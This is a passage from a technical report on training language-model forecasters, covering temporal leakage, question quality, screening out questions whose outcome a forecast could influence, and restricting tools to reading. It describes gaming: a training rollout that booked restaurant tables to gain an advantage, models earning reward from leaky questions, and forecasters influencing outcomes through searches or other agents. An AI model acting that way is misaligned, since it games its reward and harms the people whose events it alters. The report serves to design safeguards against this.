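Search engines leak far more later information, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for evidence on 393 resolved questions, with the date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages and agreed exactly with human graders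 76% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

Some of the pages had changed since publication, some showed recent headlines beside an old article, and some carried the wrong date. A page can also leak an outcome by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war reveals that there was no war by 2024. On 93 questions for which Google had returned an answer, a model scored 0.108 with the leakiest pages and 0.242 with clean ones (lower is better). The clean pages made almost no difference, since the model scored 0.244 without any pages.

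A stored archive is safer than a filtered search engine. Forecast-Dojo holds 18.8 million news articles and shows the forecaster only those dated up to the forecast date. Chandak and colleagues also used an archive and withheld everything from the month before resolution, which guards against misdated articles but removes the most recent evidence.

*ForecastGym* (2026) points out that filtering by date discards undated pages that a forecaster could have read at the time, and admits pages that were later rewritten, such as a match preview that a newspaper turned into a report of the result. ForecastGym instead runs its searches on the forecast date and saves the results, which therefore can't include later information. A developer could save evidence this way now and train a model on it once the events are over. But the developer would have to choose the searches in advance, so the model would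 get no practice in choosing its own.

The wording of a question can also leak the answer. When Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles, over 40% of those that passed the first checks contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, while training on the same number with the leaks edited out improved it.

### Detecting the leaks that remain

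A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised an outcome, but four still did significantly better on the older questions, which auditors usually read as a sign of leakage. This pattern can appear without leakage because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie proved that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can separate this advantage from leakage.

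Small leaks can improve a forecaster's score disproportionately. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gives 0.3 to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a half-remembered news report moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, the error halves and the score falls to about 0.12, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

Measuring leakage requires an outside reference, such as a reliably known training cutoff date or a similar model with an earlier cutoff. Without leakage, accuracy should change smoothly across the cutoff date, so a sudden rise in error just after it indicates that the model had memorised earlier outcomes. The similar model cannot have seen those outcomes, so the change in its scores shows how much the first model's scores would have changed without leakage. Both methods test only the model's memory. To find leaks through search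 tools, an auditor has to check the pages that the model retrieved.

### How many events a new base model leaves

Training can use only events that happened between the base model's cutoff and today. Newer models have later cutoffs, so older questions stop being useful for training them. Paleka and colleagues found that the window of usable events is shrinking because cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and new models arrive sooner.

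Forecast-Dojo's counts allow a rough estimate of the loss. Its nine-month training period, from June 2025 to February 2026, yielded 1,338 events, or about 149 a month. The next three months yielded 230, or about 77 a month. The rate fell partly because each event must open and close within its period, which excludes a larger share of events when the period is short.

Suppose AlphaBet's developers had wanted to switch in early March 2026 from GLM-4.5-Air to Kimi K2.5, a stronger model released on 27 January. They would have had one month of usable events instead of seven. At the rates above, that is roughly 77 to 149 training events instead of 1,028. With 3.9 forecast dates per event, as in the original data, they would have had about 300 to 575 dated tasks instead of 3,965. Collecting 1,028 events again would have taken roughly seven to thirteen months, and by then they would probably have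 had a newer model to switch to.

It isn't obvious that switching to the newer Kimi K2.5 would have been worthwhile. On Forecast-Dojo's test events, the trained GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.626 and the untrained Kimi K2.5 scored 0.663. On FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, Kimi K2.5 was slightly ahead, at 0.514 against 0.528.

Developers can get more out of each event by asking about it on several dates. Ye and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two versions of AlphaBet. The version trained on a single date per event scored 0.668, and the version trained on all the dates scored 0.626. The extra tasks add new evidence but no new outcomes, so 3,965 tasks provide less training information than 3,965 separate events would. The 2025 paper reports severe overfitting when a model sees questions again after learning their outcomes, so repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones.

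### Questions written by language models

News articles are a much larger source of questions. Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles, had a language model write three questions from each, and kept 52,183 after filtering. That is about 3,300 questions per month of events, more than twenty times Forecast-Dojo's rate.

Resolved questions vary widely in quality, and those written from news reports after the event can be so specific that they hint at the answer. Paleka and colleagues found one in an earlier dataset that asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. To measure such clues, they trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's four-option questions without giving it any evidence. It chose correctly up to 80% of the time, compared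 with 25% for random guessing. A forecaster trained on questions like these can earn high rewards without learning to forecast.

*Future-as-Label* avoids this problem by writing each question only from articles published before the forecast date and looking up the answer separately, so the question writer doesn't know what happened. The method discards events whose outcome the resolver cannot determine with confidence, which may favour well-reported events.

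Filtering questions can help more than adding more of them. Chandak and colleagues got better results from 10,000 fully filtered questions than from 30,000 that they had only edited to remove leaks. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air on 52,183 synthetic questions with a version of the OpenForecaster recipe. This worsened the model's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.765 but improved it on FutureX from 0.612 to 0.583. AlphaBet, trained on 1,028 market events, did better on both. The comparison doesn't isolate question quality, because the OpenForecaster version had no practice in searching and stated a probability for only one option per question.

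### Few distant events

A seven-month window cannot contain a question that takes a year to resolve. Half of AlphaBet's training tasks were due to close within eight days, and the events in *Future-as-Label* took between days and several weeks to resolve.

Archives of resolved questions include questions with distant deadlines only if they resolved early, which gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because a no would not be certain until 2036. At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early like this. A model trained on many such questions could learn that distant possibilities usually come true. The remedy is to keep only questions that would have resolved by now whatever the answer, but this removes all the questions with distant deadlines.

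The order of training also poses a difficulty. A model trained on events in date order has already learned from last week's outcomes when it forecasts this week's, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead. If the order is random, later events can reveal the outcomes of earlier ones. Chandak and colleagues tried both orders and saw no notable difference, so the problem may be minor in practice.

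The shortage matters because training may improve long-range forecasts the most. Training AlphaBet on several dates per event instead of one improved its Brier score by 0.072 on forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, but by only 0.017 on those made within three days of the close.

### Little practice with the live web

A model that trains on a frozen archive doesn't learn to search the live web. Many pipelines leave searching out of training. Mantic's model gained 7 points from training when it had tools for building its forecast and research prepared by other agents, but only 3 points without them. Good evidence therefore seems to help a model learn, but Mantic's model never practised finding it. Thinking Machines, which published the results, lists searching during training as a next step.

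AlphaBet trains the model to search, but only within its archive. To see how much this contributed, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles that AlphaBet had found and those that the untrained model had found. AlphaBet's articles improved Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016 over the untrained model's. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, while keeping the articles the same, improved the score by about 0.06. Most of the benefit therefore came from better judgement of the evidence, which a model can practise on old articles.

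*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) came closer to real conditions by letting the model search the web itself during training. The model trained on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, all from after the base model's release. A filter blocked betting sites, removed material dated after the forecast, and used another language model to check each remaining result for leaks. Training reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, but both were worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

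The filter may also have trained the model to give up on searches too early. During training, its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, partly because it stopped trying again when the filter left it no results. Afifi and colleagues regard this as discipline, but it could equally be an adaptation to a search tool that often returns nothing. In one example, the trained model had to forecast in June 2026 whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. The filter rejected the pages it tried to open, and one of its searches returned only an article from August 2024. Its forecast of 20% scored well because no meeting took place, but a forecaster using the live web should have kept searching.

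A developer can find out whether such habits do harm by running the trained model on open questions with live search. This creates no reward for influencing the outcomes as long as nobody uses the scores to update the model or choose between versions of it.

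## Screening out questions that a forecast could influence

A developer who needs more than resolved questions can add unresolved ones, but should first screen out any whose outcome a forecast could change. The screen would keep a question about tomorrow's weather, which a forecast can't affect, but remove one about what an executive will say, because the executive could read the forecast and change what they say.

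Nobody can observe a question's influence strength β before releasing a forecast, so the screen has to estimate it from four things: who would see the forecast before the question resolves, whether any of them can change the outcome, how easily they could do so, and how close the outcome is to the threshold between YES and NO.

### What current filters test

Existing pipelines filter their questions, but not for whether a forecast could influence the outcome. FutureWorld draws on 72 websites to write new questions every day, and Han and colleagues use a language model to remove any that fail one of three criteria. A question must be objectively resolvable from public evidence, concern a meaningful real-world outcome and be safe for public release. The safety criterion covers sensitive and harmful content, not influence on outcomes. One example in FutureWorld's daily benchmark is a question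 about which words Google will say on its next earnings call. It is harmless to publish and easy to check against a transcript, but a single speaker could decide the answer.

Afifi and colleagues selected Polymarket questions that had at least $5,000 in bets, a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, and a resolution 7 to 90 days later. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier pipeline by Halawi and colleagues that dropped thinly traded or subjective questions. Lee and colleagues' examples of subjective questions are "Will I finish my homework tonight?" and "My coin toss: heads or tails?" The person asking has almost complete control over the homework but very little over a fair toss, so a filter for subjectivity removes some influenceable questions by accident, along with some safe ones.

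None of these criteria tests whether a forecast could influence the outcome. This was harmless for Afifi and colleagues, whose events were in the past, but FutureWorld trains on live events. Using the price criterion in live training could even increase the risk of influence, because it favours events that could still go either way.

### How betting markets handle the problem

Exchanges that take bets on events have a similar worry, since somebody may change an outcome to win a bet or just for fun. For example, users of the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket wagered $84,000 on which words would come up in Coinbase's earnings call of 30 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Brian Armstrong, the cryptocurrency company's chief executive, ended the call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", which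 were words that people had bet on (Fortune, 2025).

The case shows how easily one person can decide such a question, but it isn't evidence that people push outcomes towards a forecast, because Armstrong read out a list of words instead of following the odds. If someone acts just because a question exists, every forecast has the same effect on the event, so training doesn't favour any forecast for its influence. Training can reward influence only if the person's response depends on the forecast, as it would if an executive chose to say words the forecaster had called unlikely.

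In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that list *event contracts*, which pay out depending on whether an event happens. Trading on these exchanges exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The law firm Katten explains that exchanges must monitor trading in real time and may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchanges largely apply this test themselves. The news site ArcaMax reports that the CFTC's March 2026 guidance lets them continue to certify their own new contracts, but encourages them to consider which categories carry a higher risk of manipulation.

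That guidance is specific enough for a forecasting company to borrow from. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, quotes its warnings about contracts that depend on a player's injury, a fight, or the actions of one person or a few people, such as a referee's decision. Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* contrasts a contract on who wins the World Cup with one on whether a star striker gets injured during it. The legal site LexBlog reports that, for the riskier contracts, the CFTC encourages exchanges to ask sports leagues whom to bar from trading. Kalshi went further in June 2026 and began verifying the employment of traders in sensitive markets, as Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets* reports. A forecasting company could likewise withhold a forecast from the few people who control the outcome.

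On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule with a separate test for contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. The agency first decides whether a contract involves one of these activities, and then whether it is contrary to the public interest. Reviews can take up to 90 days, and in them the agency weighs benefits such as price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

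The rule's definition of "involves" is useful for screening questions. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. A question screen should likewise look at what decides the answer rather than at the topic. For example, a newspaper editor decides the answer to "Will tomorrow's front page contain the word 'war'?", even though the question sounds like it is about war.

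Market rules can miss questions that a forecast could influence, because they are designed to catch deliberate manipulation. A forecast can also change an event through people who have no wish to cheat, such as fans who buy concert tickets early because they read a forecast that the show will sell out. Regulators regard broad outcomes as relatively safe because no single person controls them, but a widely read forecast can change what thousands of people do at once.

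Market abuse also includes conduct that doesn't change the outcome. The CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory in February 2026 after two cases against traders, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* (2026). One of the advisory's main concerns is the misuse of inside information. Traders can profit from inside information without changing the outcome, so a list of insider-trading cases would be a poor guide to which outcomes people can influence.

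### A scoring rubric

The rubric below turns the four estimates into scores from 0 to 2.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach:** who sees the forecast in time? | Nobody who could affect the outcome | Possibly some people who could | Almost certainly the people who could |
| **Control:** who can change the outcome? | Nobody | Only many people acting alike | One person or a small group |
| **Cost:** what would it take? | A crime, great danger or huge expense | Noticeable effort, money or embarrassment | Almost nothing |
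| **Margin:** how close is the threshold? | Very far | Uncertain | A small push would cross it |

Multiplying the scores gives a total between 0 and 16. Multiplying works better than adding because a zero on any score should be enough to rule out influence. If nobody can change an event, it doesn't matter how many people read the forecast. A developer could start by treating questions that total 4 or more as influenceable and those that total 1 or 2 as doubtful, then adjust these cut-offs after testing the screen.

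To automate this, the developer gives a language model the question, its full resolution rules, the source that will supply the answer, and the release plan, which the model needs to score reach. Before scoring, the model describes the most plausible way a reader of the forecast could change the outcome, so that a person can check its reasoning. It does both steps once for the event and once for the record of the event, because a reader might change either, and the developer uses the higher total score.

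The model should also check whether a reader could postpone or cancel the event. Han and colleagues discard questions whose answers they can't retrieve on time, an average of 35.65% of questions over five days. Some of these answers are missing because they were reported late, and others because the event was postponed or cancelled. If a forecast leads an organiser to postpone an event, the question is discarded and the forecast isn't scored, even though it might have scored badly.

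Developers have to finish screening questions and store their decisions before the first rollout. A developer who already knows the outcomes may be tempted to remove questions with surprising answers, and a model trained on the rest would learn that the world is more predictable than it is.

Here are the scores for four questions. The first three assume that a public website releases each forecast immediately, and the fourth assumes an internal dashboard.

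| Question | Reach | Control | Cost | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April be 84–85°F? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Will Google say "banana" on its next earnings call? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Will President Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Will our company's project finish on time? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

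The Dallas question is an example from FutureWorld. A change of a degree or two could flip the answer. Nobody can warm the city, but somebody could change the reading by heating the thermometer. At an official weather station this would mean trespassing and tampering with equipment, so the cost score is 0 and the total stays at 0. If the question instead resolved from an unguarded amateur station, the scores for tampering would be 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the total of 4 would make the question influenceable. Switching to a better resolution source can therefore make a question usable.

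FutureWorld's question about the earnings call has 22 options, including "banana" and "YouTube". Google's executives could hardly avoid saying "YouTube", so its margin score and total are both 0. If the pipeline keeps the options together, the whole question gets the highest total of any option, which is 8. Splitting it into 22 yes-or-no questions would let the developer keep the safe ones.

The Iran question comes from the data of Afifi and colleagues, who used it after it had resolved. It would be a doubtful choice for live training because a few officials control the outcome and might see a public forecast, though the forecast is unlikely to outweigh the political downsides of a meeting.

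The company's managers will certainly see the forecast on their dashboard, and they can cancel the project or give it more staff. If the forecast went only to outsiders with no contact with the company, reach would be 0 and the question would be safe. The same question can therefore need different treatment in two pipelines, depending on who sees the forecast.

### Testing the screen

A developer should test the screen on a labelled set of questions before relying on it. To build the set, at least two people independently label a sample of questions from the pipeline by whether a forecast could influence the outcome, write down how it could, and then settle their disagreements. Their labels are still opinions about what a forecast would do, and only measured effects can confirm them.

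The developer then compares several language models as judges on this set. Afifi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for a different task, deciding whether a search result leaked the outcome. Of five models, only Claude Haiku made no errors on their labelled cases, and the other four wrongly discarded valid evidence. This is a useful precedent for the method but weak evidence of how well the same models would detect influence. Leakage is easier to label, because a person can check whether the page reveals the outcome.

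A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence that a judge is reliable. A judge that misses 10% of influenceable questions has a 35% chance of catching all of them in a set of ten. With 30 such questions, the chance falls to about 4%.

A screen can miss an influenceable question or wrongly flag a harmless one. Its *recall* is the share of influenceable questions it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless questions it flags. Suppose 75 of a day's 500 questions (15%) are influenceable, and the screen has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. On average, it catches 67.5 of the 75 influenceable questions and wrongly flags 42.5 of the 425 harmless ones. Removing all 110 flagged questions leaves 390, of which 7.5 are influenceable.

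The 15% is only an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Influenceable share of the 500 | Questions removed | Harmless among those removed | Influenceable among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 47.5 (68%) | 2.5 of 430 (0.6%) |
| 15% | 110 | 42.5 (39%) | 7.5 of 390 (1.9%) |
| 40% | 210 | 30 (14%) | 20 of 290 (6.9%) |

In a pipeline that runs every day, a remaining share of 1.9%, or 7.5 missed questions a day, adds up to about 2,700 missed questions a year. These are unlikely to be a random mixture, and if the screen consistently overlooks one type of influence, the model gets regular practice at it. One question about a company project with β above 0.5 can also reward influence more than many questions with β near 0.1, so the developer should measure recall separately for the questions with the highest totals.

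Measuring recall precisely takes many labels. A random sample of 500 questions would contain only about 75 influenceable ones, so a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Reducing this to three points would take nearly 400 influenceable questions, or about 2,600 labelled questions. The developer can save effort by seeking out likely examples, such as bets on what someone will say, but must then report these results separately because they don't represent the daily mix of questions. People should also label some of the questions that passed the screen, though at the rates above, a sample of 100 would contain only about two misses.

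Adding a second judge reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If both judges have the same error rates as before and err independently, letting either one remove a question raises recall to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 19%. The screen then removes 155 of the 500 questions and leaves fewer than one influenceable question on average. If both judges must agree, the screen removes only 65 questions but leaves about 14 influenceable ones. For live training with immediate release, letting either judge remove a question is safer, because a false alarm loses one training example while a miss can teach the model to seek influence.

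### What to do with the questions it flags

Removing whole topics would be simpler than scoring individual questions, but it would discard far more of them. Politics made up 40% of the 2,113 training questions used by Afifi and colleagues, and cryptocurrency and finance another 34%, so removing these topics would leave only about 550 questions. Each question had attracted at least $5,000 in bets, so the mix of topics gives some indication of what users want to know. Removing politics and finance could also discard safe questions while keeping some that a forecast could influence, since some of the remaining questions concerned AI and technology, where one company's decision about a launch date can settle the answer.

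FutureWorld has enough questions to screen them individually. After its existing filters, about 2,047 remain each day, from which it picks 500 while balancing the topics. A screen that removed 22% of the larger pool, as in the 15% example, would leave nearly 1,600, so the daily batch could stay the same size, although some topics might run short. Lee and colleagues suggest drawing more training questions from public databases of weather, health and economic statistics. Weather series could safely replace some of the lost questions, but many economic series rise and fall together, so a model can learn much less from a thousand questions about them than from a thousand unrelated ones.

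A flagged question doesn't have to disappear from both training and the product. The developer can exclude it from training and still release the forecast, in which case users lose nothing immediately. Alternatively, the developer can train on it but withhold the forecast until the question resolves. A compromise is *down-weighting*, which keeps the question in both but shrinks its effect on the model. With the same batch of 500, and a weight of one fifth for down-weighted questions, the options compare as follows:

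| Treatment of the 110 flagged questions | Training questions, by weight | Forecasts released before resolution | Influenceable questions both released and trained on, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 500 | 75 |
| Exclude from training | 390 | 500 | 7.5 |
| Down-weight to one fifth | 412 | 500 | 21 |
| Withhold until resolution | 500 | 390 | 7.5 |

Down-weighting is the weakest option because it reduces what the model learns about forecasting from a flagged question by the same factor as it reduces the reward for influence. In this example, it recovers the equivalent of only 22 training questions and nearly triples the remaining influence. It makes some sense for doubtful questions, where the likely influence is small, but not for a company project with a total of 8.

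The choice between exclusion and withholding depends on whether the developer can more easily give up the training data or make users wait for forecasts. Exclusion suits a public service whose users want political forecasts today, but its model then gets no live practice on the questions those users ask. Han and colleagues found that eight days of training improved forecasts in most topics, but they trained on a mixture of topics, so this doesn't show that practice on weather and sport improves political forecasts. The developer can partly make up for the missing practice by training on resolved political questions. Withholding suits a developer who wants the training data and can let users wait. It prevents the release of a forecast from influencing the outcome, but it doesn't stop the forecaster from influencing the outcome through its tools.

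### Influence that a screen can miss

Screening questions one at a time can miss cases where a forecast on one question influences the outcome of another. Lee and colleagues propose training on groups of related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the October polls and whether that candidate will win the election. Releasing a forecast about the polls might not affect the polls but still discourage the candidate's donors and so affect the election, even if the election forecast were withheld.

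FutureWorld groups questions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, which removes near-duplicates. But questions with different meanings can still be causally linked. For example, a strike at a port may affect the price of coffee. A better screen would also have the model list which other questions in the batch a forecast might affect. If releasing one forecast could change the answer to another question, the developer should withhold that forecast or exclude the other question from training.

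The screen and the forecaster may also overlook the same routes to influence. The calculation for two judges assumed independent errors. If both miss exactly the same questions, the second judge adds nothing, and 7.5 influenceable questions remain instead of fewer than one. Similar models are likely to share some errors because they learned from similar text. Han and colleagues filter with ByteDance's Seed 1.6 and train models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Using separate models would also be sensible for an influence screen, but models from different developers can still overlook the same route.

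The forecaster has an advantage over the screen because it makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever scores well, while the screen usually considers each question once. A screening model should therefore be at least as capable as the forecaster and should never be trained on the forecasting reward. People can also test it by trying to write questions that pass even though a forecast could influence their outcomes.

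A question can become influenceable after it has passed screening. An obscure forecast may spread on social media, raising its reach, or a one-sided election may tighten, raising its margin score. FutureWorld's questions resolve the next day, which leaves little time for such changes, but questions like those of Afifi and colleagues can run for up to 90 days.

The developer can rescore open questions on fixed dates and before every new release. If a question becomes influenceable before anyone has seen its forecast, withholding the forecast is enough. If the forecast is already public, the developer should drop the question from training, whether or not the forecast looks accurate so far. But questions tend to attract attention when something unexpected happens, so dropping them leaves fewer unexpected events in the training data, and the model may underestimate how often things change.

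## Limiting the forecaster's tools to reading

Even if a question passes the screen and nobody sees the forecast, the forecaster may change the outcome while it does its research. The rollout that booked restaurant tables, for example, gained its advantage without anyone reading its forecast. A developer who trains on live events must therefore also limit what the model can do before it answers.

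Rewarding a model only for its final forecast still changes how it uses its tools. Afifi and colleagues scored only the submitted probability, yet their model learned to search less. If its tools had included a booking system and the events had still been undecided, training would have reinforced any bookings that improved its score.

### What each tool can change

Some tools leave no trace outside the developer's own machines, while others can act directly on the event.

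| Tool | What using it can change | Use in live training |
|---|---|---|
| Stored archive | Nothing | Safe |
| Dated search index | Nothing if the developer runs it, but an outside provider sees the queries | Safe if the developer runs it |
| Live search | Query logs, search statistics and pages that some sites generate from queries | Acceptable for most questions |
| Page fetching | Visit counts, and anything a site changes when someone opens a link | Approved sites only, without logins |
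| Code without network access | Nothing | Safe |
| Code with network access | Anything the network rules allow | Avoid |
| Accounts that can post, buy or message | The event itself | Never |

A dated search index returns only material that existed on a chosen date. A date filter on a live search engine also limits what the model receives, but the model's queries and page requests still reach the search engine and websites. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), for example, describes a system that sends real Google queries and fetches real pages, then removes information from after the chosen date from the search results and pages.

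Forecasters can use code to fit trends or run simulations, and neither requires network access. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents run code in an isolated sandbox with no network access, while their web tools run outside it.

### Why "read-only" describes the whole system

Each web request uses a method, normally GET to fetch a page and POST to submit a form. Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* classes GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as safe, which means that requests using them aren't meant to change anything on the server. Whether a GET request does change something depends on the site's code. A badly built booking site might confirm a reservation when someone opens a link, and even a well-built site may count the visit.

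Reading a page can affect the outcome when the question is about a count that includes the forecaster's own activity. Suppose the forecaster must predict whether an obscure video will pass 1,000 views by Friday. Eight rollouts that each open the video's page twice could add 16 views. Questions about search trends have the same problem, since the total may include the forecaster's own searches. When developers screen questions, they should therefore consider what the forecaster's tools could change as well as who might read the forecast.

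Search queries can also reveal the content of a withheld forecast. For example, a query about why a regulator might block a particular merger could show outsiders what the forecaster suspects. The search company sees every query, and some commercial websites automatically turn queries into permanent public pages. Anthropic found that its models had created such pages while working on a benchmark of hard web searches, and that later runs came across them. A single query will rarely matter, but a forecasting pipeline may send thousands.

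A forecaster can also act through other AI agents. If it can instruct an agent that has an email account, the forecaster can in effect send email. The developer therefore has to trace every tool the forecaster can reach, directly or indirectly.

Labels on tools are a starting point. Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers label whether a tool only reads and whether it reaches outside systems. An unlabelled tool counts as able to write, which is a sensible default. But the labels are only "hints", and a tool wrongly labelled as read-only can still write.

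Network rules give stronger protection because they apply regardless of how a tool is labeled. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the rules for cloud tasks in Codex, its coding agent. Internet access is off by default while the agent works. A developer who turns it on can restrict it to listed domains and to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. OpenAI designed these controls mainly to prevent data theft and to block malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but they would also stop a forecaster from submitting most forms. The list of domains is still necessary because some sites make changes in response to GET requests.

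### Date-limited search on the live web

Afifi and colleagues gave their model only tools for reading and calculating. It had up to ten turns, in which it could make three web searches, read summaries of pages, look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, retrieve financial and economic data up to the forecast date, and extrapolate trends. It ended by submitting a probability with its reasons. It couldn't write its own code.

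Training took 33 steps, each with 64 questions and eight rollouts per question. The reward was one minus the Brier score, and a rollout that never submitted a forecast got 0.55. A forecast of 50% guarantees 0.75, so the model did better by submitting a forecast than by not submitting one. The share of questions it answered rose from 79% to almost 100%.

On the 104 test questions with the most uncertain betting-market odds, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.281 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.232 for the market (lower is better). The trained model cost about one cent per question, while Opus cost 24 cents.

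If a developer used this design for live training instead of training on past events, the model still couldn't book a table or send a message, which removes the largest incentive to influence the outcome. But its searches and page requests would still reach real websites, and the reward could reinforce any small effect they had on the outcome.

### Archives in place of the live web

Replacing the live web with archives removes those small effects too, provided the developer holds the archives. In an early attempt, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) let models make up to five requests for Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. After training on real outcomes, the models answered 50% to every question. Levy blamed the randomness of single outcomes, but later added that training had divided rewards by their spread. Because of this flaw,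 the failure isn't good evidence against archives.

In 2026 Levy built a fuller "time-masked" environment whose tools resemble live ones but return only old material. Searches cover Wikipedia and a news archive, and page requests go to the Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Other tools supply financial data and Google Trends figures up to the forecast date. The developer provides access to these services, so the model doesn't need to open accounts.

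In this environment, Levy trained DeepSeek V3.1, an open model, until it beat much larger closed models on 100 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The improvement from training with as few as three tool calls per question carried over to tests with ten. One version won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus competitions in March 2026, so skills learned on archives can transfer to current events.

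Levy proposes isolating a forecaster, except for read-only access, until it gives its final output. This would stop it from influencing outcomes through its tools, but not through the release of its forecast. Levy expects the final output to be trustworthy because the reward depends only on what happens. That is reasonable for past events, but not for live forecasts that people read and act on.

### Separate models for searching and predicting

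EvoForesight, described in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), allows live search but does not train the search on the outcome reward. It splits the forecaster into two teams of AI agents. While a question is open, the search team gathers evidence from the live web and stores it with the team's reasoning. The prediction team can read this store but cannot search. After the event resolves, the prediction team makes several new forecasts from the same stored evidence, and reinforcement learning updates only that team.

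Chen and colleagues chose this arrangement to prevent leakage, since a search repeated after the event would find the answer. It also removes the reward for acting on the event, because the event is over before the rewarded rollouts begin.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points for each of two base models and improved their scores on numerical forecasts by 0.31 and 0.38. The complete system led the FutureX leaderboard for three weeks in a row, though the search team's work also contributed to that ranking. The design's reward is 1 if the option rated most likely was right and 0 otherwise. A developer who copies the design should instead use a proper scoring rule, which would also reward accurate probabilities, and should not divide rewards by their spread.

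The system improves its searching through written advice instead of weight updates. A judging model reviews past searches without seeing the outcomes, so it can't reward a search for having influenced the event. The useful lessons go into a library for later questions. Lessons from 262 rollouts lowered the Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122. Developers would bring back the reward for influencing events if they kept whichever library scored best on live questions.

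Influence is still possible through the stored material, which includes the search team's own answer to each question. If the developer released that answer and it affected the outcome, training would reward the prediction team for copying it. The developer therefore needs to withhold the search team's answers too.

### What an auditor should ask for

The developer should supply a written specification that covers permitted calls, network rules, logs and replay:

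- The specification lists every tool the forecaster can reach, including through other models, and what each can change. The system blocks everything else. The forecaster has no accounts, passwords or payment details, and its answer goes to a private store.
- Code runs without network access. All web requests pass through a gateway that the forecaster can't configure. The gateway allows only reading methods and approved sites, sends no logins and caps the number of requests per question. For past events, it also sets the date limit on every request.
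- The gateway logs the time, content and result of each request, including those it blocks. The forecaster can't edit the log.
- The developer states what evidence the training run reads, whether any tool contacts the outside world during training, and which parts of a rollout the reward updates.

Good logs let an auditor check individual decisions. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) recorded every page their date filter passed or withheld. They had the filter's language model recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning. It made the same decision on 95.7% of them, but found 14 pages that had passed despite revealing later information.

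Afifi and colleagues also had their model state its current probability with each tool call. Its estimate that President Trump would meet Iranian officials jumped from 8% to 75% after a search returned an article about negotiations, then fell to 20% after the model read that the talks were going through intermediaries. An auditor looking for influence should check for sharp rises in confidence that follow a request but aren't explained by the response.

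The auditor should also test the rules directly, for example by instructing the model to change something on a website built for the test and then checking the site's records. *OWE-Bench* ran a similar direct test for leakage. Its dated search service returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoffs, though the failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%. A separate check of the search results found later or undatable material in 3 of 300 sessions on research papers, so testing only one part of a system can miss faults in another.

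For replay, the training run must read stored search results instead of repeating the searches. *ForecastGym* stores each result with its source, query and time, and marks late collections as missing instead of reconstructing them. It reports that repeating searches after the questions had resolved returned results that nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of questions, even with date filters.

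### What the restrictions cost

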